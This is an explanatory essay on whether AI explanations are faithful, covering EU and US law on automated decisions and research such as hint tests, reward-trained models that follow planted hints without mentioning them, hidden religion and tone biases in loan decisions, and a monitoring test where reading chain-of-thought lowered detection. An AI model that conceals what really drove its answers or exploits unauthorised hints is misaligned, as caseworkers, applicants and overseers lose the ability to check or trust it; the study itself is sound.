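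Because of the word "actually", a merely plausible explanation isn't enough, at least on paper. The Austrian court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for the person to check that the decision really rested on it, which is the question of faithfulness in legal terms. The Court of Justice didn't give the customer a general power to inspect the system. If a company says the information contains trade secrets, it must show the disputed material to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Member states may not adopt a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

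In the benefits case, this standard would count against the paragraph about full shifts. If the assistant recommends an award once the caseworker removes the earlier refusal, the agency could tell the applicant so. The court suggested giving this kind of information, and the agency could get it by running the assistant twice, with and without the refusal.

The applicant may not be able to use this right, because a caseworker signs the decision and Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions. The Court of Justice narrowed this exclusion in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox explain. It is less clear how far this ruling applies to an assistant that writes recommendations for a caseworker in the same agency. To stay outside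 Article 22, the agency would have to show that its caseworkers make their own judgements, and it would need better evidence than their signatures.

Arthur Cox is concerned that companies may have to show trade secrets to a court, and hopes they can reduce this risk by preparing a simple explanation of the process and the data. This advice is sensible, but it also points to a weakness in the system. An authority usually checks an explanation only after somebody complains, and people who receive a clear and convincing explanation are less likely to complain, even if it is false.

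### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits and those that assess creditworthiness. The three articles relevant here cover the developer, the deployer and the affected person.

Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The developer must supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, its known limits and, where relevant, its training data. Under Article 14, the developer must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand what it can and can't do, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 86 gives the affected person a right to have the deployer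 explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 fits decision support better than the GDPR does, because it applies to decisions a deployer bases on a system's output, including those a person signs. But it does not clearly require the deployer to find out what caused that output. The benefits agency could write that the assistant read four documents and recommended refusal, and that the caseworker agreed because the applicant had worked full shifts. Even if all of that were true, the applicant wouldn't learn that the recommendation depended on the earlier refusal. Article 13 has a similar gap, because the instructions must describe, only "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. This leaves room for systems with little such ability.

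Most of these duties are not yet in force. Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to benefits and credit systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed this to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties, so its original date may still stand. This may matter little in practice, because the right covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter. Until the postponed duties apply, a European applicant has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

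### Two American courts and two secret scores

The United States has no general equivalent of these rights. People harmed by a secret score have instead relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires the government to follow fair procedures before taking away someone's liberty or property. Courts reached opposite results on this argument in two well-known cases.

Police in Wisconsin connected Eric Loomis with a drive-by shooting in 2013. Loomis denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee from an officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The scores were high, and the judge mentioned them at sentencing. Loomis went to prison for six years. He could see the scores and the answers that went into them,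 but the program's developer treated the weighting as a trade secret.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence imposed by a judge who had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary program. The court reasoned that Loomis could check the answers used to calculate his score, and that the score had not determined his sentence. It held that judges may consider such scores but must have other reasons for the sentence, and must not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Reports that contain the scores must also warn judges of their limits, including that the company keeps secret how the program weighs its factors.

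A plausible but unfaithful account could easily satisfy this ruling. The judge has to give reasons that would support the sentence without the score, but nobody can test whether those reasons produced it. At a later hearing, the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without the score. That may be right, but the experiments with stockings and photographs suggest that people are bad at judging in hindsight what would have changed their own decisions. Courts have less reason to accept an untested assurance about software, because an agency can run its assistant again with a document removed, whereas a court can't sentence Loomis again without the score.

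In the Houston case, the city's school district rated teachers with scores from a private company's software, which estimated how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results, and used low scores as a ground for dismissal. The teachers' union sued. In May 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' due process claim could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. Their expert had limited access to the software but couldn't reproduce the scores. The district didn't check the scores either and relied entirely on the company.

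The judge worried about ordinary mistakes, such as bad data or a fault in the code. Correcting one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores, which gave the district a reason not to correct any. The company could keep its trade secrets, but the judge wrote that the remedy was to give up the policy if the district could not use the scores without violating teachers' rights. The parties settled that autumn, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores the teachers could not verify.

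The two results can be reconciled because Loomis's judge had other evidence and said that evidence was sufficient, while in Houston the score itself could end a teacher's career. The Houston standard is also stricter than a duty to explain. Teachers needed to be able to recalculate their scores, so a fluent account of a teacher's weaknesses would not have met the standard.

That standard is hard to apply to language models. The Houston scores came from a formula, so an expert with full access could have found the correct score. An agency can rerun its assistant on the same file if the developer still offers the same version of the model, but this shows whether the recommendation is stable, not whether it is correct.

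### Letting doctors review the basis of advice

In medicine, American law has put more weight on what the professional can check. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. A developer can sell such software without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency's current reading of the Act is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from January 2026. Software is exempt if it meets all four criteria:

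1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health professional. (Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.)
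4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell health professionals what the software is for, which patients it suits and what information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including the data they relied on and clinical study results. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and flag anything missing or unexpected. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because a doctor would have no time to review this information. The FDA connects this with automation bias, which can lead doctors to follow bad advice or to overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it.

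One of the FDA's examples is a program that lists treatment options for patients with kidney failure. It identifies the practice guidelines it applies, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and reports whether any expected information was missing from the record, so a doctor can follow each step. Because the program works by matching patients to guidelines, this explanation also describes how it produced the list.

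A language model could print an identical account after reaching its recommendation in some other way. Whether this would meet the fourth criterion depends on what "basis" means. If it means reasons that a doctor can check against the record and the guideline, a sound justification is enough. If it means what the software relied on, the account has to be faithful. Much of the FDA's wording suggests the second reading. In the guidance, the FDA asks developers to identify the inputs used to generate a recommendation, and says that understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient helps doctors. But the only test the FDA proposes for this criterion is usability testing, which can show whether doctors understand an account but not whether the account is true.

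The guidance does not set a separate standard for AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026), the FDA still looks at whether the professional can understand the basis of the recommendation, whatever technique produced it. An unfaithful explanation would probably go unnoticed, since the FDA does not review exempt software before it goes on sale.

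The guidance sets stricter requirements for where information comes from. Under the second criterion, information about a patient can qualify even if doctors don't usually discuss it, but its relevance to care must be supported by "well-understood and accepted sources", such as peer-reviewed literature, clinical guidelines and medical textbooks. Other medical information must be independently verified as accurate and reliable, and must not leave out anything material. For example, a program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary, with a diagnosis based on clinical guidelines, can avoid active oversight. If the same program draws on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources, the FDA will continue to oversee it as a medical device.

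This condition is difficult to apply to language models. A developer can have the model retrieve and quote current guidelines, and a doctor can read the quoted passage in the guideline itself. But the model also draws on its training data, and it is hard to see how a developer could verify the source of a claim like the one about conditions that improve within two years.

### A label for medical algorithms, and its removal

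Hospitals need information about a tool before they buy it, long before any doctor reviews its advice. For a short time, a second federal rule, known as HTI-1, required developers to provide it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), completed the rule in December 2023. ONC certifies electronic health record software. Certification is technically voluntary, but Medicare pays less to many hospitals and doctors that don't use certified software. When ONC completed the rule, certified software supported care in more than 96% of hospitals, according to HHS (2023).

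HTI-1 required developers of certified software to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, such as an alert for sepsis. The attributes covered who had built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed and how the developer would maintain it. Developers also had to manage each tool's risks, including those to fairness, safety and privacy. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the disclosure requirement the closest the country had come to requiring a model card, a standard label that describes how a model was trained and tested. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, language models were likely to count as predictive tools when developers of certified software supplied them for decision support.

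Companies objected that HTI-1 threatened their trade secrets. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach*, the office that issued the rule replied that it saw no new risks to proprietary information. The rule's requirements for predictive tools took effect in January 2025.

The label described a tool's provenance but did not explain individual outputs. If a hospital learned from the label that a developer had trained a sepsis alert only on adults, it would know not to rely on the alert in the children's ward. A doctor there still couldn't find out why the alert had flagged a particular child. A developer could therefore fill in all 31 attributes truthfully and sell a tool that gave false written reasons for its outputs. Still, a hospital could use the attributes to decide which patients to test the tool on first.

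In December 2025, less than a year after developers had to comply, the office proposed removing these requirements. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the administration's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal, called HTI-5, covered many other parts of the certification programme and drew more than 6,400 comments. The American Hospital Association supported much of it but asked the office to keep the decision support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). In a letter about the proposed removal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared the source attributes to a nutrition label.

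The office published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It kept many of the requirements it had planned to drop, including all those on privacy and security, and removed 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. But the rule does remove the source attributes and the duty to manage risks, effective 28 December 2026.

The office gave several reasons. Developers had reported that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, the office also argued that the cost of complying discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The rule, ONC's *Health Data,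 Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), presents the wider package as a way to give developers more time for what hospitals need and to bring more competitors into the market. The department expects the package to save about $1.55 billion.

Hospitals and clinicians objected that without standard disclosures they would have to vet AI tools themselves, as The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports. Commenters on the package as a whole likewise objected that they would have to check what products could do and negotiate for features that certification used to guarantee, and that they might have to pay extra for them. The office answered that customers were probably already paying for these features and might now see what each one cost. It also assumed that developers would invest their savings rather than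 cut prices, according to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

The office's concern about readers is reasonable, since a label protects no one if nobody opens it, and a doctor on a night shift is unlikely to study a tool's training data. But the evidence on use came from developers, who bore the cost of producing the labels, and it concerned clinical users. Nonalgorithmic notes that some commenters said the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. Low use by clinicians is weak evidence of whether those staff needed the information. The office may return to AI oversight in a later rule, HTI-6, but has not committed to new disclosure requirements.

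### Who has the duty and who has the evidence

Once the label ends, hospitals will find it harder to meet their duties under the federal rule against discrimination. The rule requires them to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision support tools use factors such as race, sex or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The source attributes had covered such inputs, but from 28 December a hospital will have to get this information through its contract with the developer. A large hospital group can insist on it, while a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the developer offers.

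In most of the cases above, one organization made the decision and another held the information needed to explain it. Houston's school district decided who would lose their jobs, but a private company held the formula. A lender has to explain a refusal even if it bought the scoring model from another company. The Court of Justice avoided part of this problem in the Dun & Bradstreet case because the company that produced the assessment had to explain it. A right to an explanation from the phone company alone would have been of little use to the Austrian customer, since the phone company may have known only the result.

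Medical provider groups are also lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices based on generative AI, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The groups have an interest in shifting more of the responsibility to developers, but they are right that a hospital can't inspect a model that runs on someone else's computers.

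Deployers can still learn a good deal from their own records. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide in advance whether to cover certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic, citing coverage of records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit, reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not approved, or about 58%. Finding this out required a record of both the AI's answers and the clinicians', but not access to the model. The public learned of it only because the group sued.

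Such records show how often people disagree with a system, but not why it gave a particular answer. The benefits agency has the applicant's file and can rerun the assistant with one document removed, but it can't examine the model's internal computation if the developer hosts the model. The developer can examine the model but normally has no reason to look at this applicant's file. The applicant has the strongest interest in the answer but can neither rerun the assistant nor examine the model. To give the agency a true account, the developer would first need experiments to find out whether the model's stated reasons can be trusted.

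## Experiments that plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it

Nobody can directly observe a model's true reasons for an answer, so researchers use the hint test to introduce one they know about. They plant a clue in a question, confirm that it changed the model's answer, and then check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

### How the test works

The usual version uses multiple-choice exam questions:

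1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Read the reasoning in those cases and count how many mention the hint.

The mention rate is the count from step 4 divided by the number of cases from step 3. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions with four options each. The model switches to the hinted option on 240 of them when the hint is added, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of those 240. The mention rate is 60/240, or 25%.

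Some of those switches would have happened anyway, because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. When it switched by chance it had no influence to report, so it is unfair to count the silence as an omission. The options that the hint did not point to give an estimate of how often this happens. Each question has one original answer, one hinted option and two others. Suppose the model switched to one of those two others on 80 questions, which is 40 per option. If chance switches fall evenly across the options, about 40 of the 240 switches to the hinted option were chance too. Assuming that all 60 mentions come from the remaining 200 cases, the corrected rate is

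60 / (240 − 40) = 30%.

This estimate is rough because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A better check is to ask every question twice without a hint and count how often the second answer is the option the hint would suggest. The correction matters most when the hint is weak. If the hint had produced only 60 switches, two thirds of them would have been due to chance.

A benefits decision has only two outcomes, so the researcher has no third option to compare with but can count switches in both directions. Suppose adding an earlier refusal to 1,000 files turns 90 awards into refusals and 20 refusals into awards. Chance alone should produce about as many switches in each direction, so the estimated effect of the earlier refusal is the difference, 70 extra refusals.

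Researchers also have to decide what counts as a mention. If the hint is a professor's opinion that the answer is C, a model may note the opinion in passing and then argue for C as if it had reached that answer independently. Some studies count any reference to the hint, while others count only reasoning that presents the hint as a reason for the answer. Because there are often thousands of cases, researchers usually have another language model check them.

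### From worked examples to reasoning models

Miles Turpin and colleagues established this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one test, they ordered the answer options in the prompt's examples so that the correct answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, 2026). The models never mentioned the ordering in their explanations and instead wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

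Neither was a reasoning model. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans examined whether training a model to reason at length would fix the problem. In one test, they put a black square next to the correct answer in easy examples, then next to an option that might be wrong in the real question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the non-reasoning models, mentioned the square in 3% of the cases where it switched its answer. The reasoning models mentioned it more often but still left it out most of the time, with rates of 17% for Qwen's, 25% for DeepSeek's and 35% for Google's.

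Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known results in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 six kinds of hint. Some were fairly neutral, such as a professor's opinion or fake metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system, gave the answer, and left the model to decide whether to use it.

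On average, Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and R1 in 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers then tried to raise the mention rate by training a version of Claude on difficult maths and coding tasks, rewarding it for correct answers. They expected that a model that needed its chain of thought to solve hard problems would include more of what matters in it. The mention rate rose at first, by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, even with much more training.

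In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases. In one example, the question asks which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish and never mentions the hint. This should worry an agency that plans to train an assistant to match its past decisions, because it too would be rewarding answers regardless of how the assistant reached them.

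Anthropic accepts that the set-up was contrived and that real questions don't come with hints. The questions were also easy enough for the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. On a harder task, a model might be unable to use a hint without showing it in its written reasoning. In the experiment, however, the models mentioned the hints less often, on average, when the questions were harder.

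### Why the rates vary so much

Later studies have reported mention rates from almost zero to over 90%, sometimes for the same model. Much of the variation comes from differences in the hints and in what the researchers count.

Cornish and Rogers (2025), in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave R1 445 logic puzzles with either harmful or helpful hints. R1 explicitly acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases but mentioned fewer than 2% of the helpful ones, possibly because a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working and so has to be discussed. R1 would presumably have solved some of the puzzles without help, which would have left it less to report. But it also rechecked its answers significantly less often when the hint was helpful, so these hints were affecting its work even though it rarely mentioned them.

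In decision support, even an influence that pushes towards the right answer can do harm by making weak evidence look strong. If the assistant stops checking the medical report because an earlier decision agrees with its conclusion, the caseworker will think the assistant examined the report more carefully than it did.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints led the models to switch to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference.

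Young also ran a second classifier on the same cases. It searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. This gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and for some hints the two methods disagreed badly:

| What the hint told the model | Rate according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
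| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The model had switched to the professor's answer in every case. Its reasoning mentioned the professor nearly every time, but Claude judged that the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion only about half the time. A mention can therefore mislead as much as an omission. If the assistant wrote "the agency refused this applicant before, but I have assessed the claim afresh", the caseworker would be less likely to suspect that the earlier refusal had influenced the assessment than if the assistant had not mentioned it.

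According to Claude Sonnet 4, the models were most likely to mention hints that involved breaking rules, and least likely to mention pressure to agree with someone or with their own earlier answer. The earlier refusal in the benefits case is more like the second kind, because it isn't improper to have it in the file and it can encourage the assistant to be consistent with it.

DeepSeek R1's mention rate was 74.8% in this study, against 39% in the work by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. For example, Young's hint about unauthorised access included an instruction to use the information, whereas Anthropic's let the model choose. The calculation does not correct for answers that switched by chance, so the rates are, if anything, slightly too low. A model's mention rate is hard to interpret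 without the wording of the hint and the rule for counting mentions.

The results also depend on whether the researcher reads the model's reasoning or its final answer. Using a cruder keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. The figures for final answers are closer to what a caseworker who sees only the answer would experience.

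*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for medical questions. It gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, with an added line stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint 51% of the time, while those of the other two almost never did. Claude followed the wrong hint as often as the others, so mentioning it did not make its answers safer but would have given a doctor a reason to check them.

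Afolabi and colleagues also retried the trick of always giving the correct answer the same letter, and it barely affected these newer models. Either the models have become more robust or these questions were too easy for the trick to work. A developer who tested only with the clues used in 2023 would find almost no influence on the models' answers.

Low figures can also be misleading. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that they mentioned hints in 20.7% of trials. This figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to report. In the main experiment, the models rejected the misleading hint and answered correctly 59% of the time. The 20.7% is therefore not comparable with the rates from Chen and colleagues or Young.

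Afterwards, Mehta asked the models whether they had noticed any hints, and 99.4% of the replies to the standard version said yes. Mehta concludes that the models saw the hints and deliberately left them out. This is weak evidence of intent, because the question suggests that there were hints to notice. In a separate check, Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, and they reported finding hints 68.2% of the time. When the questions did contain misleading hints, models told to look for them also followed them more often (53.2% against 29.5%), although the two groups of questions were not matched. An agency therefore can't solve the problem just by telling its assistant to declare all influences.

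There appear to be no published hint tests of the models released in late 2026. The newest related results concern whether reading a model's reasoning helps to catch its misbehaviour. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports on a British government test in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. It missed 19% of them when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not explained the drop in detection or said how many records the comparison used, and in other experiments the reasoning text helped. But the result is consistent with the worry that a convincing explanation can lead a reader to dismiss a correct suspicion.

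### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

A hint test checks only part of what makes an explanation faithful. Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into four conditions:

- **Causal relevance:** each step matters to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the answer stays the same, the step was idle.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion comes from the stated reasoning and not from some other cause.
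- **Completeness:** the reasoning discloses every critical cause of the answer, though not every internal calculation.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as logic or the law.

A problem about a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres illustrates causal dependence. A model correctly works out that the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. If someone plants the line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" in the question, the model may go through the same steps, then copy the wrong sum and answer 32 without mentioning the planted line. The answer then appears to come from the model's steps when it came from the planted line.

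Barez and colleagues call soundness and the other three conditions jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. The second position is more convincing, because an accurate report of bad reasoning is still faithful.

A low mention rate is evidence that the model's stated reasoning is incomplete, and often that its answer doesn't causally depend on that reasoning. Barez and colleagues point out that a high rate establishes much less. A model that always mentions planted hints may still include many steps that don't affect its answer. Researchers look for such steps by editing the reasoning text.

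Many researchers have relied on the chain of thought without such checks. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods, dating from April 2024 to June 2025, and used GPT-4o to classify extracts from them. They judged that 217 of the papers depended on the chain of thought being a true account of how the model reached its answer. Such a paper might diagnose a model's errors by reading its reasoning. The share was 14 of 35 among medical papers and 3 of 13 in law and finance, though these groups are small. Most of the papers appeared before Chen and colleagues published their results, so the count doesn't show how many researchers have kept the assumption since.

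### Can a hint work without being named?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that its explanation is false. Their title responds to the first version of a paper by Barez and colleagues, released in July 2025. Zaman and Srivastava reason that a model's computation runs through many parts of the network at once, so any description of it in ordinary sentences must leave most of it out. Such omissions make an explanation incomplete but not necessarily false, and the hint test doesn't distinguish between the two. The test can also pass reasoning that mentions a hint that had no effect on the answer.

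Researchers reproduced the usual result on three small open-weight models, whose reasoning left out the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer. They then took the reasoning that had failed this test and applied two other tests of faithfulness, one that replaces the reasoning with dots and one that makes the model unlearn individual steps. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful texts passed one of these tests.

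Zaman and Srivastava next asked each question 128 times and calculated the probability that at least one of several answers would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this probability rose to nearly 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B with 16 answers, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. They take this rise as a sign that the models can report the hint but often leave it out of any one answer.

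This part of their case is weaker than it looks. Suppose a model mentions the hint in only 10% of its answers. The chance that at least one of 16 independent answers mentions it is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%.

So a model can score highly on this measure and still omit the hint nine times out of ten, and a caseworker normally reads one answer. Extra attempts barely helped the small models when the hint was a black square or a line of metadata. Zaman and Srivastava argue that this difference between hints is evidence against luck, but it would also appear if the models mentioned those two hints extremely rarely.

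Their best evidence comes from separating two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. It can act directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To measure the direct route, they add the hint to the question but keep the reasoning that the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect route, they remove the hint but insert the reasoning that the model wrote under its influence. In an invented case, the probability of the hinted answer might be:

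| Question | Reasoning | Probability of the hinted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 10% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 35% |
| Without the hint | Written with the hint, but never naming it | 40% |

The direct effect is 35 − 10 = 25 percentage points, and the indirect effect is 40 − 10 = 30. Much of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions the hint.

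Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect of the professor hint in all three small models on every set of questions. Whether the direct or the indirect effect was stronger depended on the model and the questions. Two larger models showed an indirect effect in several settings, although in one of them the reasoning written under a metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely. These results are evidence that the written reasoning can influence the answer, rather than only being added after the model has settled on one.

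Other evidence suggests that the hint often has its effect early. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Mirtaheri and Belkin, who used a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning to predict whether it would use the hint. Their predictions were about as accurate as those of another model that read the full text. Predictions from the internal activity after the reasoning were more accurate. The two findings are compatible, since a hint can steer a model from the start and the text can then strengthen its effect.

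Given this objection, a mention rate of 25% does not mean that the other 75% of explanations are fabrications. Zaman and Srivastava also rightly point out that a developer could train a model to mention planted hints without making it any more open about real influences.

But an explanation can help produce an answer and still mislead its reader. In the benefits case, the earlier refusal might lead the assistant to dwell on the full shifts, and the paragraph about full shifts might then lead it to recommend refusal. That paragraph would have contributed to the recommendation, but the caseworker would check the employer's letter and never look at the earlier decision. The hint test doesn't require an explanation to include everything, because it counts only hints that appear to have changed the answer. In decision support, an explanation that omits such a factor leaves out what the caseworker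 most needs to know. Barez and colleagues similarly reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness remains a risk.

The model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint was inaccurate. Only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned the hint, and it found just 31% of all the texts that did. Their conclusions held when they repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on texts that contained none of the hint's words.

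### Influences that nobody planted

The hint test works because the researcher already knows what to look for. It can show that a model omits a known influence, at least under the experiment's conditions, but not what else affected the answer. A model that reported every planted hint might still be swayed by an applicant's name. The ordinary version of the test also misses any influence that only supports the answer the model would have given anyway, because the answer doesn't change.

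*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) partly automates the search for unknown influences. A language model reads a small sample of applications and suggests features that might affect the decision. Software then produces two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and the tested model decides on both. The researchers compare how often the decision switches in each direction to rule out chance. Another language model then checks whether the reasoning cites the feature as a reason for the decision. The researchers report a feature as a hidden influence if the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision switched.

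One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in the application it rejected, but said good credit outweighed the same ratio in the one it approved. It never gave religion as a reason. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved those that mentioned a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, a difference that chance would produce less than once in a million tries. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision switched.

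Most of the effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found were of a similar size. The hidden effects of gender all favoured women, and those of race favoured minority applicants, although the researchers warn that the rewritten applications may have differed in other ways. They also found influences that earlier studies had not looked for. QwQ-32B favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish when the job description did not mention languages, and both Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone, which a caseworker would not notice from reading the reasoning for a single loan.

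The researchers checked their method by secretly instructing a model to favour or disfavour particular features, and the method caught 85% of these hidden preferences. It can find only influences that a language model suggests or that people add. Staff at a benefits agency could add useful ones, such as an earlier refusal, an informal tone or a letter from a particular employer. The agency could then run the test on closed files to learn which of these features change the assistant's recommendations and how often its stated reasons mention them.

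## Experiments that change the written reasoning and watch the answer

In a hint test, researchers change the question and then read the reasoning. In a second kind of experiment, they keep the question the same, edit the reasoning, and check whether the answer changes to match. If the assistant recommends refusal whatever its reasoning text contains, that text did not lead to the recommendation.

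Suppose a model is finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and its first step gives a remainder of 147. A researcher changes this to 148 and lets the model continue. If the model works from its written steps, it will answer 2 instead of 21. An answer of 21 would mean that it either corrected the mistake or found the answer without relying on that line.

### Four ways to edit the reasoning

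In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic described the main versions of this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately, inserted a mistake, reworded the reasoning, or replaced it with filler such as a row of dots.

| Edit | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | The missing steps mattered | The model could already reach the answer at that point |
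| Insert a mistake | The answer depends on the text | The model ignored the line or corrected it |
| Reword it, keeping the meaning | The exact wording mattered, in a way a reader might miss | The meaning was enough |
| Replace it with filler | The content mattered | The model didn't need the content, though the extra tokens may have given it room to compute |

A changed answer is more informative than an unchanged one, because it shows that the text had an influence. Suppose a benefits agency deletes the reasoning from 100 closed claims, and the recommendation changes in 12 of them. When it keeps the reasoning and has the model answer again, 4 change. Deleting the text therefore made a difference in about 8 cases. The other cases are ambiguous, because the model didn't need the text but may still have used it, just as someone who adds up a bill on paper might have got the same total in their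 head.

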